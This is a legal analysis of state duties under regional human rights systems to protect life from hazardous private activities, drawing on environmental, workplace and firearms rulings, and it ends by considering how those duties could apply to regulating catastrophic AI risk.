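# Right-to-life duties on hazardous activities in the Inter-American and African human rights systems, and what they could require on AI risk

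## What are these regional right-to-life rules, and who interprets them?

The right to life is the human right not to be killed without lawful cause and to have the state protect one's life. Regional human rights treaties guarantee it in the Americas, Africa and Europe, and the courts and commissions that apply those treaties accept that a government can violate it by standing by while someone else kills. They have applied that idea to death squads, polluting industry and, most recently, the illegal gun trade. Could a state also breach the right to life by leaving artificial intelligence uncontrolled? The concern is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system, misused or out of its operators' control, causes deaths on a large scale. No regional human rights court is known to have ruled on this question, so an answer has to start from what these bodies have decided about other dangers.

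### Four texts on the right to life

Each region has its own institutions for interpreting the right to life. The Organization of American States (OAS) has a commission in Washington and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José, Costa Rica. The African Union has the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in Banjul, The Gambia, and a younger African Court in Arusha, Tanzania. Europe has a single court in Strasbourg. The Inter-American bodies apply two texts on the right to life, while the African and European bodies apply one each.

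| Text | Core wording on life | Main interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man (1948), Article I | Every human being has the right to "life, liberty and the security of his person" | Inter-American Commission and Court |
| European Convention on Human Rights (1950), Article 2 | "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law"; no intentional killing, with listed exceptions | European Court |
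| American Convention on Human Rights (1969), Article 4 | "Every person has the right to have his life respected"; the law must protect it, as a rule from conception onwards; "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life" | Inter-American Commission and Court |
| African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981), Article 4 | "Human beings are inviolable"; everyone has a claim to respect for their life and personal integrity; "No one may be arbitrarily deprived of this right" | African Commission and Court |

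None of these provisions mentions companies, technology or risk. Their wording mostly concerns killing by officials. The European exceptions, for example, cover the death penalty, which later protocols abolished, and force that is absolutely necessary to stop violence, make an arrest or put down a riot.

The wider duty rests on a separate clause in each treaty. Article 1(1) of the OAS's *American Convention on Human Rights* (1969) commits the parties to respect the listed rights and to "ensure" their free and full exercise to everyone subject to their jurisdiction. European states promise to "secure" the rights in their Convention, and African states promise to adopt legislative or other measures to give effect to the Charter. The American Declaration is not a treaty and has no such clause. It matters here mainly because it covers OAS members that never ratified the American Convention, including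 the United States.

Jurisdiction is the link between a state and a person that makes the state owe that person human rights duties. A person's presence on the state's territory normally creates this link, but the Inter-American Court has also found it where a state controls an activity that harms people abroad.

Governments cannot suspend the right to life in a crisis. Article 27 of the American Convention lets a state suspend some rights in war or public danger, but not Article 4, which protects the right to life. The African Commission takes the same view of the African Charter. The European Convention also bars suspension, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. So a government that considered AI development a matter of national survival could not suspend Article 4 on that ground, though it could still argue about how much protection the article requires.

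### Answering for what others do

A positive obligation is a state's duty to act to protect a right, in addition to not violating it. The Inter-American system took its version from *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), one of the first contested cases before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

Manfredo Velásquez was a student whose activities the Honduran authorities considered dangerous to national security. On 12 September 1981, heavily armed men in civilian clothes seized him in a car park in central Tegucigalpa and drove him away in a car without number plates. He never reappeared. The Inter-American Court found that between 100 and 150 people disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984, many of them for good, and that the kidnappings followed the same pattern. Honduran courts did not process any of the habeas corpus petitions filed for Velásquez. When the government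 finally offered an investigation, it was carried out by the armed forces, who were themselves the suspects.

Honduran law treated such acts as crimes, and there was no evidence that the government had ordered them, but neither fact excused Honduras. The Court relied on the word "ensure" in Article 1(1). It held that to ensure rights, a state must organise all the structures through which it exercises public power so that they can protect people's rights in law. The state must therefore prevent violations, investigate and punish those that occur, and see that victims receive compensation.

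An unlawful act by a private or unidentified person can make the state internationally responsible, "not because of the act itself, but because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing or responding to it. Most of the later law depends on this principle.

Due diligence is the standard courts use to judge a state's efforts to prevent harm. The Court required reasonable steps but did not list them, because they vary with each country's law and conditions. It also held that a violation does not, in itself, prove that the state failed to take preventive measures. The Court's short guide to its later environmental ruling, *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 on the Environment and Human Rights* (2017), describes this as an obligation of behaviour rather than of result. A claimant who shows that people died must therefore also identify a reasonable step that the state did not take.

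Under *Velásquez*, however, a state can sometimes breach its duty of prevention before anyone is hurt. It does so if it leaves a person at the mercy of official bodies that torture and kill with impunity, even if that person comes to no harm. The Court was writing about security forces and did not extend the point to people whom a private business endangers.

*Velásquez* is also weaker authority on private killings than its fame suggests. The Court was convinced that men acting under cover of public authority had taken Velásquez, so it did not need the rule on private acts to decide the case. It added that Honduras's failure to act would have breached Article 1(1) even without that proof, but it was referring mainly to the failure to investigate after the kidnapping. Firmer support came later, notably in 2009, when the Court held Mexico responsible for failing to protect three young women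 whom unidentified killers had murdered in Ciudad Juárez.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015) states the rule in general terms. A state can be responsible for killings by non-state actors if it approves of, supports or acquiesces in them, or if it fails to exercise due diligence to prevent them or to ensure proper investigation and accountability. The European Court has read a comparable duty into the first sentence of Article 2. All three systems therefore agree that a state can violate the right to life through someone else's act, but they differ on how far the duty reaches and how much warning the authorities must have had.

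### Judgments, advisory opinions and general comments

Those rules come from several kinds of document, and an argument about AI could rely more heavily on some than on others.

A judgment settles a dispute over whether a particular state violated the rights of particular people, and the court can order compensation. The Inter-American, European and African Courts all issue judgments. Under the American Convention, any person or group may petition the Inter-American Commission, but only the Commission or a state party may take a case to the Inter-American Court, and the state concerned must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. This can be slow. The petition about Velásquez reached the Commission in October 1981, the case reached the Court in April 1986, and the Court gave its judgment in July 1988.

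In cases of extreme gravity and urgency, the Convention allows the Court to order provisional measures, which are interim orders to prevent irreparable harm. In *Velásquez*, two men were murdered in January 1988, one whom the Court had summoned as a witness and another who had already testified, and the Court ordered Honduras to protect the other witnesses.

An advisory opinion answers a legal question without any victim or accused state. Under Article 64 of the American Convention, any OAS member can request one, even if it never ratified the Convention, and OAS organs can do so within their own fields. The African Court can give advisory opinions to African Union members, the Union's organs and African organisations that the Union recognises. The European Court's power is narrower and mainly serves the highest national courts of states that have opted in. An advisory opinion lacks the binding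 force of a judgment, but the Inter-American Court expects national authorities to take its opinions into account.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can refuse a request for an advisory opinion. *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* (2017) repeated that the Court's advisory power should not, in principle, be used for abstract speculation with no foreseeable application to concrete situations. A government that wanted an opinion on catastrophic AI risk would have to overcome that objection, presumably by tying its questions to existing AI systems and companies.

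A general comment is a commission's own reading of a treaty article, which it can issue without a state's request or a case before it. The African Commission issues general comments on the Charter, but the Inter-American and European Courts do not issue documents of this kind.

### Where the four central documents came from

The African text, General Comment 3, is the oldest of the four that matter most here, and it grew out of the campaign against the death penalty. The Commission's working group on executions and unlawful killings decided in July 2014 to write it, in light of a declaration from a continental conference on abolition. As more African states gave up executions, the group wanted to draw attention to the many other threats to life. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, helped draft the comment. The Commission adopted it at its session in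 Banjul in November 2015.

The Commission reads Article 4 as protecting a dignified life, not just survival, so its interpretation covers famines and epidemics as well as police shootings and deaths in custody. The Commission said it was interpreting an existing right, not setting new standards, but a critic could reply that such a broad reading comes close to setting them.

Colombia requested the 2017 opinion, OC-23/17 (the environment opinion), on 14 March 2016. It described major new infrastructure projects around the Caribbean that could seriously damage the sea because of their size and permanence. Part of its population lives on the islands of San Andrés, Providencia and Santa Catalina and depends on fishing and tourism. Colombia feared that the projects would put more sediment in the water and increase pollution from shipping, and that some of the damage would be irreparable. It asked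 what the American Convention required of the states responsible.

Colombia's request did not name Nicaragua. But *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*, a case summary by ESCR-Net, a network of social rights organisations, gives as background the alarm over a planned canal across Nicaragua and its possible effects on San Andrés. At the public hearing in March 2017, Guatemala's delegates made the connection openly, pointing out that Colombia and Nicaragua were already litigating at the International Court of Justice. The Inter-American Court replied that it had no dispute to decide and went ahead with the opinion.

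In its opinion of 15 November 2017, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also broadened the question Colombia had asked. Colombia had asked only about people living in an area under a special treaty regime, with the Cartagena Convention on the Caribbean marine environment in mind, and had attached four conditions. The Court dropped the conditions and refused to limit itself to the sea, reasoning that the issues mattered to every state. It asked instead whether a person outside a state's territory may fall within that state's jurisdiction when environmental duties are at stake. Without that change, the opinion would have been about Caribbean waters and of little use to anyone thinking about AI.

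Colombia returned to the Court in January 2023, this time with Chile, to request an advisory opinion. According to Climate Case Chart's *Request for an advisory opinion on the scope of the state obligations*, the two governments stressed the vulnerability of Latin American communities and ecosystems and argued that the region needed common standards to speed up action on climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) reported that the process drew more participants than any before it, with more than 260 written observations and more than 180 delegations at five days of hearings in Barbados and Brazil. The Court adopted OC-32/25 (the climate opinion) on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July. Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, highlights the enhanced due diligence standard that the Court set for the climate emergency, which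 is stricter than the ordinary test.

The firearms opinion, OC-30/25, has a lower number than the climate opinion, although the Court adopted it six months later. Mexico requested it in November 2022, while it was also suing American gun companies in United States courts. Mexico's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2022) reports that traffickers bring more than 500,000 guns a year into the country from the United States, and that between 70 and 90 per cent of the guns police recover at Mexican crime scenes were trafficked from there. Mexico has one legal gun shop, run by the army, which sells about 38 weapons a day to civilians. These figures come from a litigant, but the legal questions do not depend on their being exact.

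The seven questions mainly concerned whether careless or deliberate marketing by gun companies can undermine the right to life, what states must do about it, and whether a state may shield such companies from victims' lawsuits. The Court adopted its answer on 3 December 2025 and issued it on 5 March 2026 (Neff, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Issues Opinion on Illicit Firearms Trafficking*, 2026). At the time, Mexico was pressing Washington to stop the flow of guns (ICIJ, *Human rights court calls on governments to crack down on weapons trafficking*, 2026). Of the four documents, this one deals most directly with a commercial product that private companies make and sell in one country and that other people use to kill in another.

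## What must a state in the Americas do about dangerous activities on its territory?

*Velásquez* left open which steps a state must take to prevent harm. In *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered much of that question for activities that damage the environment. Under paragraph 144 of the opinion, a state must at least regulate activities that could cause significant damage, supervise them, require an impact assessment, prepare for emergencies and limit any damage that still occurs. It must also notify and consult other states that the damage could reach.

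The Court derived these duties from the right to life and the right to personal integrity, which protects a person's body and mind under Article 5 of the American Convention. Due diligence remains the standard for all of these duties.

### The threshold of significant damage

The duty to prevent covers significant damage. In paragraphs 134 to 137, the Court took this threshold from environmental treaties, the International Court of Justice and the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts rules of international law. The Commission defines significant damage as more than detectable, though it need not be "serious" or "substantial". The damage must have a real harmful effect, for example on health, property or industry, that is measurable by objective standards.

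In paragraph 140 the Court said that any environmental harm that may violate the right to life or to personal integrity counts as significant. An activity that could kill people would therefore probably meet that threshold. A government would instead argue about how probable and how close the deaths were, which is a separate test.

The Court also limited the duty. A state need not prevent a risk that nobody could foresee, although it must keep looking for activities that carry significant risk. Its positive obligations must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities (para. 120), and it may still license mining and other extraction (para. 138).

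Within those limits, a state's effort must be proportionate to the danger (paragraph 142). The required effort can also increase over time, because new scientific or technological knowledge may call for different measures. Safeguards that satisfied the duty when a plant opened may be inadequate ten years later. The duty applies equally to developed and developing states.

### Rules, inspections and impact assessments

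The duty to regulate (paragraphs 146 to 151) starts from Article 2 of the Convention, which obliges states to adopt the laws needed to make its rights effective. The Court requires rules that take account of the level of risk, reduce the threat to life, and work in practice. It was most specific about the law on impact assessments, which must make clear which activities and effects an assessment covers, how the process runs, who is responsible for each part, how the result affects approval, and what happens if someone skips the procedure.

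The state has a duty to supervise both public bodies and private companies (paragraphs 152 to 155). It needs independent monitoring, with the means to investigate and punish abuses and compensate victims. Riskier activities need closer oversight. The state must keep monitoring a project's effects after approving it. In practice, a government needs inspectors who do not answer to the operator and who keep visiting after it has issued the licence.

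Until 2017 the Court required impact assessments only for projects on the land of indigenous communities. In paragraphs 156 to 170 it extended the requirement to any activity that carries a risk of significant environmental damage, whether the state or a private company runs it. The assessment must be complete before work starts, and preferably before the developer settles the site and design, when changes cost less. An independent body with the right technical skills must carry it out under state supervision. If a private firm does the assessment, the state must take steps to ensure that the firm is independent.

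The assessment must also cover cumulative effects, including those of existing projects nearby and of associated works such as an access road. Each state may decide the assessment's detailed content in its own law or when it authorises the project. The Court called public comment only "recommendable" in paragraph 168, although elsewhere in the opinion it recognised a right to take part in environmental decisions.

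The Court listed 25 OAS members, including the United States, Canada and Brazil, whose own laws already required environmental impact assessments. The opinion made this common planning rule a human rights duty, so people harmed by a project can cite a missing assessment when they claim a violation of the right to life.

### Emergencies and neighbouring states

Under paragraph 171, the state of origin, on whose territory the activity takes place, should have a contingency plan for environmental emergencies. The Court was not quite consistent about the plan's purpose. In paragraph 171 it is to minimise the consequences of a disaster, but in the summary in paragraph 174 it is to minimise the possibility of one. A cautious government would therefore plan to do both.

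Under paragraph 172, the state must limit the damage even if it took every preventive step beforehand. It must act immediately and use the best available science and technology, even if it does not yet know where the pollution came from. The Court's examples include cleaning up the pollution, containing its spread, collecting information about the incident and the remaining risk, and warning the people and states in danger.

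Duties towards other states fall under a separate obligation to cooperate. A state must notify any other state that could suffer significant cross-border harm as soon as it learns of the risk (paragraphs 187 to 196), which may be before the impact assessment is complete. The notice must contain enough information for the other state to judge the possible effects itself.

The state of origin must then consult the other state and negotiate in good faith, and it must neither authorise nor start the activity while the talks last (paragraphs 197 to 205). It does not need the other state's consent unless a treaty requires it. The Court cited an International Court of Justice ruling, on a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, that a state may build at its own risk once the negotiating period has ended.

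States owe the duties to notify and consult to each other, so a fisherman across the border has no obvious claim of his own under them. But the Court said in paragraph 182 that a state's cooperation is important in judging whether it protected people outside its territory. In paragraph 208 it called the exchange of scientific and technical information a positive trend, but it stopped short of making this a general duty. A government with a hazardous project must therefore give its neighbours the information they need to assess the danger, but it need not share all the science behind the project.

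### A separate right to a healthy environment

The Court also recognised a right to a healthy environment, separate from the right to life (paragraphs 56 to 63). The Protocol of San Salvador, a regional treaty on social rights, already guaranteed this right but allows individual petitions only about trade unions and education. The Court found that Article 26 of the American Convention, in which states undertake to realise economic, social and cultural rights progressively, also protects the right.

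The right to a healthy environment protects forests, rivers and seas for their own sake, "even in the absence of the certainty or evidence of a risk to individuals". It is also a collective right, owed to present and future generations. A claimant who relies on it could in principle win by proving serious damage to a river, without showing a risk to anyone, whereas a claimant under Article 4 has to connect the state's failure to a danger to somebody's life.

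Judge Eduardo Vio Grossi agreed with the rest of the opinion but not with this use of Article 26. He argued that the article commits states to gradual progress and does not create rights that the Court can enforce. He also warned against giving the impression that a state could face an international court without its consent. The Court did not adopt his view, though the vote was sometimes close. In February 2020, the Court found a violation of this right for the first time in a contentious case, which concerned indigenous communities in Argentina. The judges split three to three, and the president's vote decided it.

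By inference, this second ground would help with AI only where the danger comes from harm to the natural environment, for instance if someone used an AI system to sabotage a chemical plant. For deaths that involve no environmental damage, a claimant would have to rely on the right to life and show that the duties in the opinion apply outside environmental law.

### Fireworks, lobster diving and a smelter

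In paragraph 141 of its environment opinion, the Court traced the duty to regulate and monitor risky activities to its earlier judgments on health care. One concerned a man who died in a Brazilian psychiatric clinic, and another a three-year-old girl in Ecuador who caught HIV from a blood transfusion. Later judgments applied the same duty to dangerous workplaces.

On 11 December 1998 a fireworks factory exploded in Santo Antônio de Jesus, in the Brazilian state of Bahia, killing 60 people (40 women, 19 girls and one boy). According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Workers of the Fireworks Factory* (2020), the factory was a group of sheds in fields, and most of the explosive material lay where people worked. Most of the workers were poor women of African descent with little schooling, who earned half a real, about 40 US cents, for every thousand fireworks. Children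 worked there from the age of six. The workers had no training or protective equipment. A criminal court had convicted one of the owners in 1996 over an earlier explosion.

A 1965 Brazilian decree made fireworks a controlled product and required manufacturers to register and the military authorities to inspect them. The factory held a three-year registration certificate from December 1995. The Inter-American Commission argued that Brazil had offered no proof of any inspection in that time. Brazil replied that the company had the licence it needed and that nobody had specifically reported unlawful conduct at the factory to the inspection agencies.

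The Court rejected that defence. It found Brazil responsible for violating the rights to life and personal integrity, as well as children's rights, because it had not inspected a business it knew to be dangerous. ESCR-Net (2021) concludes from the case that a state must actively enforce protective rules as well as enact them. A licensing authority cannot just wait for complaints about a high-risk business it has licensed. The Court also found discrimination, unsafe working conditions and a failure of justice in the Brazilian courts.

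The Court ordered compensation and medical and psychological care for the victims and their families. It also ordered regular inspections of fireworks production and a development programme to give people in the town other ways to earn a living. A news report on the judgment describes it as an order to overhaul safety policies at fireworks plants (Teixeira, 2020).

None of this depended on environmental damage. The victims were inside the factory, and the blast and their working conditions harmed them.

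The case of the Miskito divers against Honduras, which the Court decided in August 2021, was also about work. The Miskito are an indigenous people of the Caribbean coast, and many of the men dived for lobster for commercial fishing boats. They dived too deep and too often, with poor equipment and little training, and the authorities did little to inspect the boats. Of the 42 victims, 34 suffered decompression sickness, which occurs when a diver surfaces too fast, and 12 of them died. Seven others died in a fire on a boat. A boat owner abandoned a teenage boy at sea in a canoe, and nobody saw him again.

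Honduras accepted responsibility and reached a settlement with the victims, which the Court approved. The state had violated rights including those to life, health and safe working conditions. It agreed to pay compensation, provide medical care, improve health services in the region and strengthen its regulation and supervision of industrial fishing. The judges explained the state's duties regarding private companies at some length, but the judgment is weaker authority because they did not have to answer a government that rejected those duties.

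La Oroya, by contrast, is an environmental case. It concerns a town in the Peruvian Andes where a metal smelter opened in 1922 and emitted lead, arsenic, cadmium and sulphur dioxide under both private and state ownership. In 2006 Peru's own Constitutional Court ordered the health authorities to act, with little effect. In November 2023 the Inter-American Court held Peru responsible for violating the rights of 80 residents, including the rights to health and a healthy environment. For two residents who had died, it also found a violation of the right to life. Peru had known about the pollution and failed to regulate and supervise the smelter properly. In 2017 it had even loosened its air quality limit for sulphur dioxide.

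The remedies went well beyond the 80 residents. Peru had to study the contamination of air, soil and water and plan its repair, revise its air quality standards to protect health, and make sure the smelter's operators met them. It also had to offer medical care, and relocation for residents who wanted to leave. The judgment turned duties from an advisory opinion into binding orders against Peru.

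The three cases support some duties on the environment opinion's list more than others. The Court has required states to license, regulate and inspect dangerous businesses outside environmental law, and a claimant could cite the fireworks judgment for those duties without an analogy to pollution. But a claimant would still have to argue by analogy that the right to life requires an impact assessment or notice to foreign governments before a company trains or releases an AI system.

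### What European law already required

The European Court reached a similar position years earlier. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. Poor families had built homes beside it without permission. Experts reported in May 1991 that methane could explode there. The authorities took no effective action, and in April 1993 an explosion brought down a mass of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

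The European Court found that Turkey had violated Article 2 twice, by failing to prevent the deaths and by imposing only trivial penalties on the responsible officials. It awarded the family damages. In its view, the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or not, that may put lives at risk, and especially to inherently dangerous industrial activities.

In paragraph 148 of the environment opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights quoted the central passage of that judgment. Under that passage, the state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and require everyone involved to take practical measures to protect people. It must also have procedures for finding faults in the process and errors by those in charge. The Inter-American duties to regulate and supervise are largely a more detailed version of these requirements.

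*Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) applied the same principle to a workplace, so European law did not confine the duty to pollution either. Men who repaired ships at a state-owned yard had breathed asbestos dust for decades, and one of them died of a cancer that asbestos causes. The European Court held that the government knew or should have known of the danger by the early 1970s. Malta's later laws did too little in practice, and the workers did not receive adequate information. The Court found a violation of Article 2 for the man who died and of Article 8, on private and family life, for the others, and awarded damages.

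In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, the European Court also required warnings and emergency measures. The comparison with the Inter-American list then looks like this:

| Inter-American duty | European counterpart | What the list adds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | Licensing and safety rules under *Öneryıldız* | Fuller wording |
| Supervise | Supervision and procedures for finding faults | Mostly wording, though the demand for independent monitoring is more explicit |
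| Require impact assessments | Proper studies before complex environmental decisions | A general duty with set conditions |
| Plan for emergencies and mitigate | Warnings and emergency measures under *Budayeva* | Mostly wording, with more detail on clean-up and containment |
| Notify and consult other states | No equivalent in the case law on Article 2 | New duties within human rights law |
| Protect a healthy environment | No separate right in the European Convention | A second legal ground |

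The gap between the Inter-American and European courts on impact assessments has narrowed. The Inter-American judges observed in paragraph 159 that the European Court had examined formal assessments only where national law already required them. In October 2025, in a case about Norwegian oil licences, the European Court held under Article 8 that a state must carry out an adequate and timely assessment before it authorises an activity that could seriously worsen climate change. That ruling concerned climate harm, so whether it applies to other dangers is as uncertain as whether the Inter-American rule does.

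Notifying other states is also less new in practice than it appears from the table, because many European governments already have to do it under environmental treaties. The Inter-American Court added that cooperation is relevant to whether a state has protected the right to life.

The European and Inter-American courts differ more in their remedies than in the duties they impose on states. In *Öneryıldız* and *Brincat*, the European Court awarded money, and it usually leaves the choice of wider reforms to the government, under the supervision of other European states. The Inter-American Court ordered Brazil to inspect an industry and Peru to plan the clean-up of a town. If it found a state in breach over a dangerous AI system, it could order the state to set up inspections as well as compensate the victims.

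## What must states require of companies whose products can kill?

In the fireworks, diving and smelter cases, the victims worked for the business that endangered them or lived beside it. A gun maker's victims may live in another country, and someone other than the maker fires the gun. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights dealt with that situation in its firearms opinion, which it adopted unanimously, according to Infobae's *¿Desde cuándo México planteó la solicitud sobre armas de fuego* (2026).

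### Seven questions become one

Mexico based its request on foreseeability, arguing that American gun companies knew from news reports, academic studies and police requests to trace weapons that traffickers were taking their products across the border. The companies still sold to any distributor or dealer with a United States licence, even where there were signs of straw sales, in which one person buys a gun for another. Gun homicides in Mexico rose from fewer than 2,500 in 2003 to more than 17,000 in 2019. Mexico linked the rise to the end of the United States assault weapons ban in 2004.

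Four of Mexico's seven questions were about responsibility for careless or deliberate marketing of guns. They included whether gun companies are responsible for it under international law, whether states must regulate gun sales more tightly, and whether a state that fails to prevent or punish such marketing violates the right to life. The other three concerned victims' access to justice. One was whether a law that gives gun companies immunity from victims' claims is compatible with Articles 8 and 25 of the American Convention, which guarantee a fair hearing and judicial protection. Mexico did not name a law in that question, but the United States' Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil claims against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products.

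Noroeste's *¿Violencia armada?* reports that the Court replaced all seven questions with one about states' human rights obligations in the face of illicit arms trafficking. This dropped the separate question of whether companies are responsible under international law. It also focused the opinion on trafficking, which is already a crime in both Mexico and the United States, rather than on the wider question of how freely a country may allow gun sales to its own citizens.

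### What the Court required

The Court found a "duty of due diligence regarding activities that may result in illicit trafficking of firearms", in the translation ICIJ published. ABC Color's *La CorteIDH indica a los Estados sus obligaciones contra el tráfico ilícito* (2026) lists its four parts: to regulate, to supervise companies, to provide effective remedies in court, and to cooperate with other states.

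Under the duty to regulate, states must ensure that guns carry marks and that officials can register and trace them. They must keep records of where guns are made and located, who transfers them and which ones the police confiscate. Before arms enter or leave the country, the state must assess whether the transfer could undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. States must also secure their own arsenals and the guns they seize, so that these do not reach the illegal market.

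The rules on companies are the most relevant to AI. *Firearms Trafficking Comes to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, a Just Security article by Mexico's legal adviser, sets them out. Mexico requested the Court's opinion, so the article's claim that the Court largely adopted Mexico's arguments needs some caution. Under paragraph 91, states must ensure, as part of their duty of oversight, that private companies adopt compliance measures to avoid or reduce the risk that their business leads to human rights violations. In paragraph 92, the Court cited its judgments on the Miskito divers and La Oroya for the idea that companies must themselves take preventive steps to protect their workers and surrounding communities. Under paragraphs 97 to 99, states must also regulate, and companies must carry out, measures to mitigate harm and hold companies accountable for damage.

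The legal adviser reads these passages as widening responsibility beyond the state. That is true in the sense that the Court described what a responsible gun company does, but only states can be defendants before the Inter-American Court. *Corporate Duties of the Arms Industry at the Inter-American Court*, an article written before the opinion, notes that the Court has consistently held states responsible for their own omissions and not for the companies' actions. In practice, then, these duties bind gun makers through national law, and a state that fails to pass or enforce such a law is in breach.

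According to the legal adviser's summary, paragraph 102 requires states to provide effective remedies for harm "at the national and transnational levels". This applies whether the state or a third party caused the harm, if the state can be shown to have fallen short of its due diligence duties of prevention. A Mexican family could cite this to argue that an exporting country's courts must hear their case.

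The Court did not decide whether an immunity law breaches that duty, and each side has read the omission in its own favor. Jonathan Lowy, a lawyer for Mexico in its suit against the gun industry, told ICIJ that the opinion makes clear that the American shield law is contrary to basic principles of human rights law. Keane (2026), in *Mexico's Attempt to Co-Opt International Courts for Gun Control Falls Flat*, wrote for the gun industry's trade association that the Court "did not even criticize, much less reject" the law. A critical post on EJIL: Talk!'s *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* page takes the middle view that the Court developed most of the reasoning it needed to answer the question and then stopped. Keane is right that the Court neither criticized nor rejected the law, but it is hard to see how a state that bars a claim from the outset could be offering the effective remedy that paragraph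 102 requires.

The opinion came too late for Mexico's main lawsuit, which the United States Supreme Court had unanimously rejected in June 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted unlawful sales. The Mexican magazine Proceso's *Estados deben de regular la comercialización de armas para evitar tráfico ilícito* called the opinion a consolation prize. Mexico's second suit, against five gun shops in Arizona, continues. Lawsuits like these could still succeed because, as the Asser Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court rules for gun companies, but legal pathways remain open* points out, the justices did not accept that gun companies have blanket immunity.

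The duty to cooperate covers joint investigations, shared information, technical help and common policies on arms control. Noroeste stresses that the Court treated cooperation as a legal duty tied to human rights, not a political choice. The environment opinion had already required states to notify and consult their neighbours about hazardous projects, but here the Court also expects them to work together against criminals who exploit differences between two countries' laws.

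In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the European Court found a violation of Article 2 after a student shot ten people dead at a college in Kauhajoki. The police had interviewed him about his internet posts the day before but left him his licensed pistol, which the Court held they should have taken as a precaution. That judgment concerns one gun owner and the police of his own country, while the Inter-American Court was writing about the supply chain, including companies that never meet the person who fires the gun.

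### The two objectors

The Court received 64 written submissions, and the legal adviser counts 62 in support of Mexico. The other two came from the United States and the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association.

The United States argued first that the request was in effect a lawsuit against it. Mexico's questions were general, but its background section was all about American guns, and the United States has never accepted the Court's power to judge it. The United States also objected that an American appeals court was considering the same shield law Mexico was asking about, and that answering would require the Court to settle disputed facts.

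On the merits, the United States also argued that human rights treaties generally bind states, so a private company's conduct is not by itself a violation. It said that treaty drafters who wanted states to control private conduct had said so explicitly, as in the conventions on racial discrimination and discrimination against women, and that the American Convention has no such wording. *Velásquez* weighed against this position, but the United States argued that the decisive question in that case was whether the government had supported the act, acquiesced in it or allowed it without taking preventive measures, whereas American authorities were working hard against trafficking.

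The United States also argued that if the right to life already required states to control gun companies, later arms treaties would be redundant. States in the Americas adopted a regional convention on illicit firearms in 1997, and a United Nations protocol followed in 2001, both decades after the American Convention. The objection is serious but not decisive, because a later treaty can spell out in detail what an older, vaguer duty already requires. The Court used the treaties in this way, as a guide to what due diligence means for guns.

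The United States also listed its efforts, including the 1968 Gun Control Act, new trafficking crimes and the training of more than 4,000 Mexican officials. It denied having any duty, but a state defending its due diligence would cite much the same efforts. A court would then compare those efforts with the danger. One American operation on the southern border seized nearly 2,000 guns in six months, while Mexico's disputed estimate is that more than 500,000 are trafficked each year.

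The trade association NSSF made several of the same points in its *Amicus Curiae Submission in Response to the Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023). It added that Americans have a constitutional right to own guns, which they could not exercise if lawsuits drove the makers out of business. It also argued that the real source of the violence is the drug cartels and Mexico's failure to control them. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because a supplier's government can fail to take a reasonable step against the killing even if the cartels are its main cause.

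The Court asked about trafficking in general, and so avoided ruling on American facts or on a statute that American courts were interpreting. That probably made it easier to set aside the objections about disguised litigation, but it also left the immunity question unanswered.

### What Judge Pérez Manrique wanted added

Judge Ricardo Pérez Manrique agreed with the opinion but wrote separately on what it had left underdeveloped. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Inter‑American Court's Warning Shot* sets out his points. His most important point is that a state that fails to regulate its arms industry may be responsible for human rights violations in another country when the weapons end up there.

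He also thought that parent companies should be liable for abuses in their supply chains, and that courts should accept *forum necessitatis*, which lets a court hear a case with little connection to its country when the victim has nowhere else to bring it. He wanted more discussion of the people gun violence hits hardest, including children, adolescents and women.

His first point exposes a weakness in paragraph 102. The Court promised remedies for transnational harm, but a victim abroad must still show that the exporting state owed them human rights duties. The environment opinion offers one way to show this, but it is unsettled whether that opinion covers a product that is exported and then causes harm in a criminal's hands. A concurring opinion shows where the law might go, but it is not a holding of the Court.

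### From guns to AI models

The Court was writing about guns, so applying its reasoning to AI is an inference. But the gun case resembles AI risk more closely than the pollution cases do, because a private company in one country makes a product, a stranger misuses it, and people in another country die. A government that hosts an AI developer could not defend itself just by saying that the developer is private or that a criminal did the killing. The United States made both arguments about guns, and the Court still found that states have duties.

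Each of the main duties has a rough counterpart for AI:

| Duty for guns | Nearest equivalent for AI | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and trace weapons | Register powerful models and keep records of their use | A copied model has no reliable serial number |
| Assess exports for risk | Assess a model before its release | One upload can reach every country at once |
| Secure state arsenals | Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | Companies hold most of them, not governments |
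| Make companies adopt compliance measures | Make developers test models and act on the results | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Give victims at home and abroad a remedy | Let foreign victims sue the developer | Victims may be unable to show which model helped the attacker |

A state could reasonably require more monitoring from an AI company that runs its model on its own servers than from a gun maker. American authorities traced 25,884 guns seized in Mexico in 2024, and 18,249 of them, or 70.5 per cent, came from the United States. Keane replies that such figures cover only the guns that Mexico submits and the authorities can trace. In 2008 that was about 4,000 out of almost 30,000 seized. So even guns, which carry stamped markings, often cannot be traced. The AI company can see what users ask of its model and cut them off, which a gun maker cannot do with a rifle it has sold. Once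 the company publishes the weights, it loses that control, so the state would need to act before release.

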